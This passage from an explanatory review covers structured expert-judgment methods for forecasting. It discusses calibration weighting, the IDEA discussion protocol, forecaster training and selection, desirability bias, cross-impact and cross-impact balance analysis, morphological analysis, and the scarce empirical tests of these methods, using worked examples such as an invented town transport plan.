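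Colson and Cooke say that in real studies, removing one question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports a stronger criticism by Bolger and Rowe, who calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, while studies usually have ten test questions. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) accept that so few questions can reveal only large differences between experts, but say these differences are usually large.

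There is good evidence that differences in experts' scores on test questions aren't just luck. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel. If some experts had scored better only by luck, the shuffled panels would have looked much like the real ones, but scores in the real panels varied far more than chance could explain. Test questions can therefore identify very overconfident experts, who are common. When Calleo re-analysed 45 studies, three-quarters of the 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. Ten questions are much less useful for deciding which of two decent experts deserves more weight.

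This is a reason not to rely on a single expert, but the usual cut-off tends to give one or two experts nearly all the weight. In a study of political violence, all 15 experts who answered every question had calibration scores below 0.001, yet one of them received 98% of the weight. The test questions were also related to each other. Eight of the 21 were about terrorist attacks in different regions in the same year, so one unexpected global surge could have made an expert wrong on all eight. Calleo estimated that the 21 questions contained about as much information as 11 independent ones.

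Calleo also simulated panels and scored them on new questions, using a penalty for badly placed ranges. Compared with equal weights, weights with the usual cut-off reduced the penalty by at most 6% and sometimes increased it slightly, while weights without a cut-off reduced it by 13 to 19%. Although the experts were simulated, the result suggests using the test to reduce the influence of poor performers rather than to select a single best expert.

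The answers to the test questions must also be known before the study ends, so none of these results shows who is better at forecasting events thirty years away.

### Letting experts talk

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the private estimates and revision of a Delphi study but adds a discussion. Participants investigate a question and answer it alone, giving a lowest and highest plausible value before their best guess. They then see and discuss each other's answers, while a facilitator encourages them to compare evidence and settle what the question means. Afterwards, they make a second private estimate, and the organisers aggregate these mathematically. Participants lose some anonymity in the discussion, but they don't have to reveal or defend their final answers, or reach a consensus.

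Hanea, McBride and colleagues reported that the IDEA protocol performed well against an equally weighted average and a prediction market on geopolitical questions (*Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, 2017). Three other studies measured what changed after the discussion. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues asked 76 people about 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish (*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 2018). Hanea, Burgman and colleagues used questions from the IARPA tournament, in which their team competed against the Good Judgment Project (*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*). Wintle, Smith and colleagues asked 25 people, mostly young psychologists, whether 25 published findings had held up when other researchers repeated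 the studies (*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, 2023).

| Task | Real forecasts? | Change after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Reef measurements | Yes | 36 of the 44 people who revised their best estimates became more accurate |
| Geopolitical events | Yes | Most participants' Brier scores improved |
| Repeated experiments | No, the results already existed | 254 judgments improved, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same |

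The improvements were modest. In the study of repeated experiments, the average Brier score fell by 0.03. Before the discussion, individual scores had ranged from 0.13 to 0.25. In the reef study, the typical individual had an error score of 0.042, while the typical group had 0.032 before discussion and 0.027 after it. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from averaging and one-third from the second round. The groups' ranges were supposed to contain the truth 80% of the time, and did so 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% after.

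None of these studies had a control group that answered twice without talking, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. Dalkey's students did not improve when they reconsidered without feedback, which makes the feedback or the discussion a likelier cause. However, his students were answering almanac questions. Hanea and colleagues found that people who posted more comments and read more of the shared material had better scores, but this may only be because diligent people both forecast well and participate more.

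#### Reasons and wording

It is unclear how much sharing reasons, as well as numerical estimates, improves a panel's accuracy. Dalkey found no benefit from circulating students' explanations, but later research cited by Hanea and colleagues suggests that feedback improves accuracy only if it includes reasons. This may be because specialists have more knowledge to share than students do. A marine biologist, for example, may know of a survey that nobody else on the panel has read. Wintle and colleagues found that people who gave a wider variety of reasons were more accurate, but couldn't tell whether looking for more reasons would improve other people's accuracy.

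Discussion clearly helps by exposing badly worded questions. In the reef study, two people's estimates of starfish density moved closer to the truth by more than 20 animals per two-minute survey after discussion. A density of just 0.22 per survey is enough to signal the start of an outbreak. Hemming and colleagues attribute most such large corrections to people having misread the question, although agencies that collected the data had already reviewed the wording for clarity. In a conventional Delphi study, an expert who has misunderstood a question may look like a dissenter, and the organisers may never discover the misunderstanding.

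Background figures in a question can also influence the answers, because people tend to stay close to any number they have just seen. Hemming and colleagues therefore included past data only when they were public and necessary for clarity. This conflicts with the advice to show panellists a base rate. A reasonable compromise is to collect the first private estimates without the figures, then show several base rates before collecting the second.

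### Training, teams and selection

The best evidence on training and teamwork comes from the Good Judgment Project's randomised comparisons. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that training of less than an hour reduced Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of four years. The training taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for common errors of judgment. This is a large improvement for so little training, and a Delphi organiser could easily offer something similar before the first round.

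*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) found that working in teams also improved accuracy. Hanea and colleagues note that these teams did not receive formal feedback on everyone's first estimates, as IDEA groups do, so the benefit did not depend on showing people a group average. Both projects relied on volunteers with no stake in the answers. Hanea and colleagues caution that discussion may work less well among people who compete for status or have information to protect, as experts from rival companies might.

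Selecting forecasters by past scores had a larger effect than training them, though some of the elite forecasters' advantage may have come from working with each other. The IDEA team also formed groups of top scorers, without telling the members. These groups did better than the others in every year they were used, but with only about ten people in each, the difference was not statistically significant.

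The usual substitutes for a forecasting track record are poor guides to accuracy. In the reef study, years of experience and self-rated expertise did not meaningfully predict accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not people whom their peers had recommended. Participants who had published at least one paper or technical report were slightly better calibrated, but publishing more made no difference. In the IARPA data, people who gave narrow ranges were no more accurate than people who gave wide ones. A knowledge test predicted accuracy somewhat better. Wintle and colleagues gave their participants a 22-question quiz on statistics and research methods, and those with higher scores made better final judgments, though each extra correct answer was associated with a Brier score only about 0.006 lower.

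### Shared errors and shared hopes

*Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* describes consulting diverse groups as best practice, because members bring different perspectives and can question each other's reasoning. There is also a statistical argument. For any set of estimates,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates.

If the true value is 50 and two panellists both estimate 70, their average is off by 20. If one estimates 30 and the other 70, each is still off by 20, but their average is right. Diversity therefore helps when it makes panellists err in different directions, but adding members for diversity can make the average less accurate if their errors are much larger than the existing members'.

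Real panels often err together. Nane and Cooke examined a 2018 study in which 20 experts on ice sheets answered 16 test questions. On one question, the truth was at or above the 95th percentile given by 18 of the experts. Overall, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the truth fell within the experts' distributions, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. The 2% figure understates how much the experts differed, because the truth's average position can be the same for an expert who is badly overconfident in both directions as for one who is well calibrated. But the 55% figure shows that the experts shared many of their errors, and reweighting the same 20 people could do little to correct those.

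Experts in the same field may also want the same developments, and people tend to rate events they want as more likely, a tendency known as desirability bias. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed the experiments and found a consistent effect in laboratory card games, where participants predict whether the next card will win or lose them money, but little good evidence of one in other tasks. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) found that Delphi panellists also tended to give higher probabilities to developments they wanted. These were real forecasts, but without outcomes to compare them with, the pattern is hard to interpret. People may choose to work on developments they already think will succeed, and then come to want them.

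The 1987 rehabilitation panel too often predicted that new treatments would arrive, which is the kind of error that desirability bias would cause. But the tournament's traders also overestimated the chances of dramatic events that few of them can have wanted, so hope is not the only explanation. An organiser can check for the bias by asking panellists how likely they think each development is and how much they want it. If those who want a development most also give it the highest probability, the organiser can report their forecasts separately from the others' and recruit more people who have nothing to gain from it.

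## How do cross-impact and morphological analysis work?

The panels described so far mostly judged one question at a time, but many plans depend on combinations of events. For example, a town deciding whether to reserve land for a railway station needs to know how likely the station is with and without a large new housing estate nearby. In both cross-impact analysis and morphological analysis, experts judge such problems one pair at a time, and a computer combines their judgments. In the probabilistic form of cross-impact analysis, experts give a probability for each pair. In cross-impact balance, they rate the direction and strength of one item's influence on the other. In morphological analysis, they decide only whether the two can exist together.

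### Probabilities and dice

In 1968, Theodore Gordon and his colleague Hayward turned the card game made for Kaiser Aluminum into a computer program at the University of California, Los Angeles. Experts rated the impact of each event on every other from −10 to +10, and the program played the game many times. Gordon later described a version that uses conditional probabilities, the probability of one event if another happens.

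Analysts draw the list of events from published work and interviews, and merge events that overlap. A development missing from the list can't affect the results. Experts then give each event an initial probability of happening by a given year, and a new probability assuming that each of the other events happens, taken one at a time.

The initial probabilities can mean two things. Suppose an expert thinks the station has a 40% chance, largely because the estate will probably go ahead, but would have only a 10% chance without the estate. If the analysts want probabilities that already allow for the other events, the expert should answer 40%, and the later calculations mainly check whether the expert's numbers are consistent. If they want each event judged as though the others had not occurred, the expert should answer 10%, and the program adds the effect of the estate. An analyst who mistakes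 the 40% for the second kind of probability will count the estate's effect twice.

#### Which numbers can be true together

When the initial probabilities allow for the other events, the rules of probability limit what the experts can say next. Let A be the station, with a probability of 0.4, and B the estate, with a probability of 0.5. The expert says that the station's chance rises to 0.7 if the estate goes ahead. The overall chance of the station has to be the average of its chances with and without the estate, weighted by how likely each case is:

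P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

0.4 = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × P(A given not B)

The last term must therefore be 0.1. The chance of the estate, given that the station opens, is then 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.4, or 0.875. Imagining 100 possible futures may make it easier to see why.

| | Estate | No estate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| No station | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

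The expert's two totals and one conditional probability determine the rest of the table.

Now suppose the expert says 0.9 instead of 0.7. The station and the estate would then occur together in 45 futures, but the station opens in only 40. The number of futures with a station and no estate would have to be −5, and the probability of the station without the estate would be −0.1. No possible world fits these answers. In general, the conditional probability must lie between two limits:

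(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(B) ≤ P(A given B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

It must also lie between 0 and 1, like any probability. The permitted range here is 0 to 0.8. Gordon recommends returning such contradictions to the experts, since only they can decide which number to change. The expert could lower 0.9 to 0.8, or decide that 0.4 was too low for the station and raise it to at least 0.45. Gordon thinks one of the method's main benefits is what people learn while resolving these conflicts.

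Estimates can stay within the limits and still be incoherent, as Gordon's example about the chemical industry shows. The experts give a sixfold expansion in the use of plastics a 15% chance, and more government intervention in innovation a 20% chance. They say that the expansion would raise the chance of intervention to 30%, and that intervention would lower the chance of the expansion to 10%. Both answers are within the limits, but the first implies a 4.5% chance that both events happen (0.15 × 0.30), and the second implies a 2% chance (0.20 × 0.10).

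The experts' reasoning is sensible if they are describing causes, since more plastic leads to demands for regulation, and regulation holds back plastic. But their answers contradict each other as probabilities, because if one event makes another more likely, learning that the second has happened must also make the first more likely. The question "If this event happens, what is the new probability of that one?" is ambiguous, because experts could answer with either the effect of one event on the other or what they would infer about one from learning that the other had happened.

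Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, avoid this ambiguity by asking experts only how many times more likely one event becomes when another is known to happen. This multiplier is the same in both directions, which halves the number of questions. For the station and the estate, it is 0.7 / 0.4 in one direction and 0.875 / 0.5 in the other, both equal to 1.75. Experts still find it difficult to give coherent estimates. In Roponen and Salo's invented example about an island's electricity supply, multipliers that look reasonable produce probabilities for nuclear and renewable power that add up to 1.014 instead of 1.

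#### Running the simulation

Once the judgments are complete, the program picks an event at random and draws a random number to decide whether it happens. It then adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events, picks another event, and continues until it has decided them all, which produces one scenario. After thousands of repetitions, the share of scenarios in which an event happens becomes its new probability.

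The program adjusts the probabilities using *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The station's odds are 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67, and with the estate they are 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. The estate therefore multiplies the odds by 3.5. Suppose a new university campus would have the same effect by itself. Adding 30 percentage points for each project would wrongly make the station certain. Multiplying the odds by 3.5 twice gives 8.2, or a probability of 89%.

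This keeps probabilities below 100%, but it assumes that the campus matters as much after the estate as before it. If the railway company needs only one large source of passengers, the second project adds little, and 89% is too high. The experts can't correct the error because nobody has asked them about the two projects together.

#### Changing one input

Analysts can then change one number and run the program again. Changing a doubtful judgment shows whether it matters enough to deserve more work. To test a policy, they change the probability of the event it would affect, or add the policy to the list as a new event. Gordon says the results are often unexpected, and analysts can trace them back through the matrix to find the chain of effects that produced them.

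Some surprising results, though, come from the way the program works. If the council guarantees the estate, the estate's probability becomes 1. The expert has already said that the station would then have a 70% chance, but the program gives about 55%, because half of its runs settle the station's outcome first, at the original 40%, before the estate's.

Gordon's published tests show the same effect. In one, he makes government intervention certain. The experts had said that this would raise the chance of declining returns on conventional research from 20% to 40%, but the program's result is 29%. He gives eight such results in two tests, all within about one percentage point of the midpoint between the initial probability and the experts' conditional probability. A chronological order might make more sense than a random one, but anyone using these results to choose a policy should know which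 order the program follows.

A policy test also assumes that the experts' answers describe causes. Roponen and Salo give the example of a building with a heat alarm and a smoke alarm. If one goes off, the other probably will too, because a fire triggers both, but setting one off by hand won't trigger the other. Likewise, the station and the estate may both depend on the region's economic growth. The expert would then be right that the station is more likely in futures with the estate, but the council might not make the station any more likely by subsidising the estate.

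### What pairs of events leave open

Ten events require 100 judgments, consisting of ten initial probabilities and 90 conditional ones. These are too few to describe fully how the events might combine. Ten events that each either happen or don't can combine in 1,024 ways, and a complete description needs a probability for every combination. Since these must add up to 1, 1,023 of them determine the last. If the 100 judgments are coherent, they contain only 55 separate pieces of information, one for each event and one for each of the 45 pairs, because the two conditional probabilities for a pair can be calculated from each other once the initial probabilities are known.

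A case with three events shows why the missing values matter. Each event has a 50% chance, and learning whether one happens doesn't change the chance of either of the others, so the expert answers 50% to every question. If the three events are fully independent, the chance that all of them happen is 12.5%. But the same answers also fit a world in which either none or exactly two of the events happen, with each of the four possible outcomes equally likely, so all three never happen together. They also fit a world in which either exactly one or all three happen, again with four equally likely outcomes, and there the chance of all three is 25%. If the events are failures of three safety systems, an engineer would mainly want to know the chance that all three fail, and the expert's answers only show that it is between 0 and 25%.

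Gordon says that interactions among three or more events may be important, but that asking about them would make the work much harder. A study with 40 events already needs 1,560 conditional judgments, and Gordon warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". He adds that the method assumes experts judge conditional probabilities better than unconditional ones, and that nobody has proved this.

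The software therefore has to fill the gaps. Gordon's version fills them with the random order and the multiplied odds. Simulation also struggles with rare scenarios, since one with a chance of 1 in 10,000 will appear only about once in 10,000 runs. Roponen and Salo instead calculate a coherent set of probabilities that matches the experts' answers as closely as possible. Several sets may fit equally well, and their software then tends to choose one that spreads probability fairly evenly. This is a reasonable default, but it doesn't come from the experts. Their method can also look for the highest probability a scenario could have without contradicting the fitted answers. If that figure is far above the default, the experts have told the analysts very little about the scenario.

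Panula-Ontto (2016), in *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis*, reports that people rarely use or understand cross-impact methods, and suggests that this may be due to a lack of practical software and unclear documentation. He thinks the methods are mainly valuable for revealing indirect effects, which can make a seemingly unrelated event important to the outcome of interest or cancel out the effect of an apparently important one. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* calls the technique very complex and suggests it for particularly important decisions.

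### Scores instead of probabilities

Cross-impact balance makes the experts' task easier by not asking them for probabilities. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed it in 2001 for a German study of the liberalisation of European electricity markets. Experts choose the factors that matter and the states each could take, such as a high or low fuel tax. They then score how strongly each state promotes or hinders every state of the other factors, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).

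The matrix below is an invented example for a town's transport. Each row shows how one state influences the states in the columns.

| Influence of | High tax | Low tax | Frequent buses | Sparse buses | Light car use | Heavy car use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High fuel tax | – | – | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Low fuel tax | – | – | −1 | +1 | −2 | +2 |
| Frequent buses | 0 | 0 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
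| Sparse buses | 0 | 0 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| Light car use | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 | – | – |
| Heavy car use | −1 | +1 | −2 | +2 | – | – |

A high fuel tax discourages driving and helps pay for buses. People who drive little are more willing to vote for the tax, and they keep the buses full. The scores in each group add up to zero. Weimer-Jehle (2009) recommends this in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* but does not require it.

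To test a scenario, the program adds up the rows for the scenario's states. Suppose the scenario is a low tax, frequent buses and light car use. Frequent buses pass because their total is +1 (−1 from the low tax and +2 from light car use), compared with −1 for sparse buses. Light car use fails because its total is −1 (−2 from the low tax and +1 from frequent buses), compared with +1 for heavy car use. The low tax also fails, because light car use favours a high tax. The scenario is therefore inconsistent.

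A scenario is consistent if no factor has an alternative state with a higher total than the chosen one. In symbols, *z*ᵢ is the chosen state of factor *i*, and *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *l*) is the score for its influence on state *l* of factor *j*. The rule is

Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *l*)

for every factor *j* and each of its states *l*, where the sums cover all the other factors. Ties are allowed.

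Only two of the eight scenarios pass this test. One has a high tax, frequent buses and light car use, and the other has a low tax, sparse buses and heavy car use. Each sustains itself, so a town might remain in either for a long time.

Indirect effects influence the result without anyone having to work them out. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people influence each other's opinions, and each can agree, disagree or be indifferent. Only two of the 243 combinations are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray have the same opinion, although neither directly influences the other.

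#### From one scenario to another

Analysts can also use the scores to explore how an inconsistent scenario might change. The program replaces any state that doesn't fit with the one that has the highest total, recalculates the totals, and repeats. In the example with five people, Weimer-Jehle reaches a consistent scenario after five rounds.

But the result can depend on what changes first. Suppose the town starts with a low tax, frequent buses and light car use. If the council raises the tax first, the town immediately reaches the consistent scenario with frequent buses. If people start driving more first, the bus service declines and the town ends up in the other consistent scenario. If every state that doesn't fit changes at once, the town alternates forever between two inconsistent scenarios. The matrix doesn't indicate which of these is most realistic.

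Analysts often use cross-impact balance to produce pathways through successive periods. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) adds ways to explore how such pathways change after a one-off shock, under a different set of scores, or when the scores are uncertain, and illustrates them with a pathway to decarbonisation. Ross describes the approach as "structured expert judgement stepped through time" and warns against treating the pathways as empirically validated. The share of runs that end in a given state is not the probability of that state. The illustration uses data from simulated panels of the kind described in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), rather than judgments by human experts.

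#### The case for scores

The best argument for scores is that experts often know the direction of an effect but not its size. A transport planner may be sure that heavy car use harms bus services, but have no basis for saying whether it lowers the chance of frequent buses from 50% to 35% or to 20%. Any probability the planner gave would be falsely precise. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, argues that surprisingly few methods exist for problems that are too complicated to think through unaided but too poorly understood to simulate mathematically. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, at the University of Stuttgart, recommends CIB for similar topics.

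Weimer-Jehle also cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can reliably process only about seven interacting elements at once. Later research suggests the number is even lower. Ten factors can influence each other in 90 ways, so a group that writes scenarios by discussion alone is likely to miss some contradictions, while a computer can check every combination. If someone disputes the result, the analysts can point to the scores that produced it.

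Adding scores still requires strong assumptions. In the town's matrix, an influence of +2 exactly cancels out two influences of −1, although the experts may have meant only "moderate" and "weak". These assumptions can change which scenarios are consistent. If frequent buses reduced car use by 3 points instead of 1 (and sparse buses increased it by 3), and if car use had no effect on the tax, four of the eight scenarios would be consistent instead of two. One of the four would have a low tax, frequent buses and light car use.

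Real towns may also differ from the matrix because it leaves something out. A dense old town with almost no parking could well have cheap fuel, good buses and little traffic. One limitation Weimer-Jehle lists is that the method studies people's mental models of reality, not reality itself.

### Are scores safe for risk assessment?

Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, argue that cross-impact methods without probabilities are unsafe to use when assessing the risks of a facility such as a nuclear waste site. These methods can leave out plausible futures. That may not matter to a planner who wants a few different futures to discuss, but risk assessments for dangerous facilities are supposed to be conservative. They may overstate a risk but should not understate it, because failing to act on a real danger usually does far more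 harm than taking an unnecessary precaution.

To find the total probability of an accident, an analyst multiplies each scenario's probability by the chance of an accident in that scenario, then adds the results. Omitting a scenario leaves its contribution out of the total. Suppose the consistent scenarios have a combined probability of 60% and a 1% chance of an accident, while the inconsistent ones have a combined probability of 40% and a 10% chance. The true risk is 0.6% + 4%, or 4.6%, but an analyst who treated the consistent scenarios as the only possible ones would report 1%.

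The number of omitted scenarios can be very large. Salo and colleagues cite a 2006 example from Weimer-Jehle in which only three of 324 scenarios were consistent. They also construct small matrices in which no scenario passes. They accept that such matrices may reflect contradictory judgments, but object that experts get no guidance on avoiding contradictions. Weimer-Jehle's later book treats a shortage of scenarios as a practical problem. One way to deal with it is to admit scenarios that narrowly fail the test.

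That produces more scenarios, but it doesn't answer the objection about risk. An inconsistency of one point has no fixed relationship to probability, so nobody can tell how much risk the missing scenarios carry. Salo and colleagues concede that an analyst can avoid understating the risk by deliberately including dangerous scenarios and allowing for those left out, but they object that the method provides no way to check whether the allowance is large enough. Ross accepts this limitation and says the extended version provides neither scenario probabilities nor conservative limits on risk.

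#### Calculating the worst case

Salo and colleagues propose a method that keeps every scenario and doesn't require exact probabilities. Experts give ranges, and a computer finds the highest and lowest total risk compatible with all of them. Suppose one safeguard has a 40% chance of failing, a second has a 50% chance, and a disaster requires both to fail. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the chance of a disaster could be from 0 to 40%. If the experts add that the first safeguard has a 60 to 80% chance of failing when the second fails, the range narrows to between 30 and 40%.

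A regulator can compare the range with the highest risk it would tolerate. The facility is safe enough if the upper limit is below that level, and not safe enough if the lower limit is above it. If the level falls within the range, the experts need to provide more information. To avoid contradictions, the computer can also work out which answers to each new question would be compatible with the earlier ones before the question is asked.

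Salo and colleagues demonstrate this with a planned nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium. They describe its future using nine factors, such as earthquake severity and how fast the concrete barriers degrade. These factors combine into 1,152 scenarios. The table shows how the upper limit on the probability of a radiation dose above the safety threshold fell as they added information.

| Information used | Upper limit |
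|---|---|
| Ranges for the probability of each state | 57.6% |
| Also ranges for the links between related factors | 57.1% |
| Also near-independence of the six factors that nothing else in the model influences | 42.7% |

These numbers only illustrate the method and don't assess the real site. Learning which factors were related hardly changed the limit, but assuming that six others were almost unrelated reduced it by about a quarter. Experts in a typical cross-impact workshop would probably spend most of their time on the related factors. When estimating risk, the assumption that certain failures are independent may deserve more attention, because it can make a system look much safer.

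Salo and colleagues are right that a set of consistent scenarios is not enough for risk assessment when a decision depends on the total probability of harm. However, their alternative requires an estimate of how dangerous every scenario is. For Dessel, they could take those estimates from existing models of the repository. No such models exist for the political future of a region, and honest ranges might be so wide that the calculated risk could be anywhere from negligible to very high. The decision-maker would at least learn how little the experts know. Scores may still help people think about such a subject, as long as nobody mistakes the surviving scenarios for the likely ones.

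### Morphological analysis

In Fritz Zwicky's procedure, analysts first state the problem precisely. They then arrange its dimensions and the possible values of each in a table that Zwicky called a *morphological box*, examine the combinations, and choose the best for their purpose. Zwicky wanted to consider every combination, including strange ones, because he thought people tend to reject unfamiliar solutions too early.

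The table below is an invented morphological box for the town's transport plan. Each of its six columns is a dimension with four possible values, and a plan consists of one value from each column.

| Funding | Buses | Central parking | Road space | New housing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tax | Every 5 minutes | None | Mostly cars | In the centre | Town council |
| Road tolls | Every 15 minutes | Residents only | Mostly buses | Along bus routes | Regional government |
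| Parking fees | Hourly | Paid | Mostly bicycles | On the outskirts | National government |
| National grant | None | Free | Equal shares | None | Referendum |

There are 4⁶, or 4,096, possible plans, too many to discuss one by one. Ritchey's version of the method, which he developed in Sweden from the 1990s, reduces the number by checking pairs of values. Six dimensions form 15 pairs, and each pair of dimensions has 4 × 4 combinations of values, so there are 240 judgments. A group can make these in a few days. Cross-impact balance would need 480 scores for the same table, because buses may influence parking differently from how parking influences buses.

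Ruling out a single pair of values removes many plans. Parking fees can't fund anything if parking is free, so every plan that combines the two is impossible. The other four dimensions can each take any of four values, so this one judgment eliminates 4⁴, or 256, plans. Reserving most of the road for buses makes no sense in a town without any, and ruling out that pair also eliminates 256 plans, some of which the first pair had already eliminated.

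Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for excluding a pair. The pair may be a *logical* contradiction, such as free parking and revenue from parking fees. It may be *empirically* implausible, such as housing along bus routes in a town with hourly buses, if experience suggests that nobody would build there. Or a group may exclude it on *normative* grounds, for example rejecting road tolls combined with housing on the outskirts as unfair to poorer commuters. The three reasons should be kept separate because a pair that people find unacceptable can still happen.

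#### How many plans remain

How many plans remain depends heavily on how strict the group is. If it struck out 24 of the 240 pairs at random, about 800 of the 4,096 plans would remain on average. Striking out 48 would leave about 130, and striking out 72 would leave about 16. Real contradictions tend to cluster around a few values, so the actual numbers will differ. Still, two competent groups could end up with very different sets of plans if one treats "unlikely" as "impossible" and the other doesn't.

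Pairwise checks also miss problems that involve three or more values. The town may be able to afford any two of frequent buses, free parking and new cycle lanes, but not all three. Each pair passes the check, so a plan with all three stays on the list. Checking every set of three values would take 1,280 more judgments, so in practice the group has to look for such problems among the plans that remain.

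Once the judgments are complete, people can use Ritchey's software to select one value, such as parking fees, and see which values of the other dimensions are still possible. They can also start from the outcome they want, such as housing in the centre, and see which kinds of funding are compatible with it. This can be useful in a workshop, particularly when participants come from different departments and have never considered how their plans constrain each other.

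In the earlier fuel tax example, any two states of different factors can occur together. A town can have a low tax and frequent buses, or frequent buses and heavy traffic. Morphological analysis would therefore keep all eight scenarios, while cross-impact balance keeps only the two in which the influences support each other.

#### A set without probabilities

Neither set contains probabilities, and counting the surviving combinations does not supply them. If 65 of 130 remaining transport plans have a bus every five minutes, that isn't evidence that the town has a 50% chance of getting one. Had the analysts split "every 5 minutes" into "every 4 minutes" and "every 6 minutes", they might have counted 130 plans out of 195 with one of those two frequencies, or 67%, even though nothing about the town had changed.

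To turn the set into a forecast, someone would have to estimate how likely each plan is. With 130 plans, the average probability would be less than 1%, and experts have little experience judging probabilities that small. The estimates would also have to leave some probability for the plans the group excluded, except the logically contradictory ones, because towns sometimes adopt plans that their own experts considered unworkable or unfair.

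## Have cross-impact and morphological analysis been tested against events?

Hardly anyone has compared the results of cross-impact analysis with later events, although many of its forecasts were for dates now long past. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* found no empirical studies of the method's accuracy, only theoretical arguments that it should be accurate because it checks forecasts for consistency and makes experts consider how events affect one another. At least one empirical test had been done, on engineering projects, but there seem to have been no later tests on other subjects.

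Many old studies could be checked against events. Gordon mentioned a 1974 study of events that could affect air traffic in Paris up to 1990, a 1977 study of nuclear power, and a CIA analysis of the future of Rhodesia, which became Zimbabwe in 1980. He didn't report how accurate any of them were. Mullins's review for Bryce Space and Technology showed that researchers can score hundreds of old forecasts if someone funds the work.

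Battelle, an American research organisation that sold cross-impact studies to companies and governments, probably had the best opportunity to test the method. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) reports that clients commissioned well over 100 projects, each covering up to 24 factors. If the projects averaged 15 factors, they produced about 1,500 pairs of forecasts, with one forecast in each pair made before the cross-impact calculation and one after. Scoring both sets against events would have shown whether the calculation improved accuracy. Millett, who had worked on such studies since 1982, recommends the method from experience but gives no accuracy figures.

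### A missile that had already been built

Gordon and Hayward tried their 1968 program on a decision the United States had already made, to deploy the Minuteman intercontinental missile. Reproducing a known outcome is weak evidence that a method can forecast, even if the analysts are scrupulous, because they know which developments to include and whether each one should make the others more or less likely.

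Small differences in the chosen cross-impacts can have a large combined effect. Suppose a missile starts with a 30% chance of deployment, and five favourable developments then occur. If each multiplies the odds by 1.2, the chance rises to 52%. If each multiplies them by 2, it rises to 93%. Either multiplier could pass for a moderate effect, and someone who knows that the missile was deployed will tend to find 2 more natural. For a matrix of 20 events, an analyst has to choose 380 cross-impacts this way, with only one outcome to match.

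A stricter test would include cancelled weapons, such as Skybolt, an air-launched missile that the government abandoned in 1962. Analysts who didn't know the history would use disguised descriptions to fill in a matrix for each weapon. If the deployed weapons got clearly higher probabilities than the cancelled ones, hindsight could not explain the difference.

### Twenty-one engineering projects

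The best direct test of cross-impact analysis is *Validating Cross-Impact Analysis in Project Risk Management* (Bañuls, López-Vargas and colleagues, 2016). Two senior managers at an engineering company chose 13 events that matter in a consulting project. Four are starting conditions: a suitable team, well-understood requirements, an appropriate approach, and support from someone important at the client. Five are developments during the project, such as whether the client cooperates, and four are final outcomes. The managers based their probabilities on company records and more than 20 years of experience.

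Bañuls and colleagues tested the model on projects from the year after it was built, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit their results. They entered each project's starting conditions and compared the model's predictions with what happened. The model was wrong 6.35% of the time. The paper reports 22 projects, but its percentages fit 21, which would mean 12 errors in 189 predictions.

When the researchers also entered what had happened during the projects, errors on the four final outcomes fell from five to three out of 84, a rate of 3.57%. The first error rate is not directly comparable because it also covers the five developments. The last column of the table shows how often a forecaster who always predicted success would have been wrong if the projects had succeeded as often as the company's earlier ones.

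| Final outcome | Model, starting conditions only | Model, with later developments | Always predicting success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered on time | 10% | 5% | 40% |
| Customer satisfied | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| As profitable as planned | 14% | 10% | 30% |
| Good for the company's image | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Average | 6% | 4% | 30% |

This is a good result if the new projects resembled the old ones. But the paper doesn't report how many of the new projects succeeded, and if nearly all did, always predicting success would also have worked well.

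The model also had information that the base rate ignores, so a fairer comparison would be with a simple rule that uses the same four starting conditions, such as predicting success on every outcome if at least three are met and failure otherwise. The paper lists the model's predictions for all 16 combinations of starting conditions, which makes 64 predictions of final outcomes. The rule gives the same prediction in 58 cases and the opposite one in four. In the other two, the model gives success and failure equal probability. One of the four differences is for projects where only the requirements are poorly understood. The model predicts an unsatisfied customer, which is more plausible than the rule's prediction of a satisfied one. But a manager could have made nearly all the same predictions by counting how many conditions were met, so the test provides little evidence about whether the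 cross-impact calculation was worth doing.

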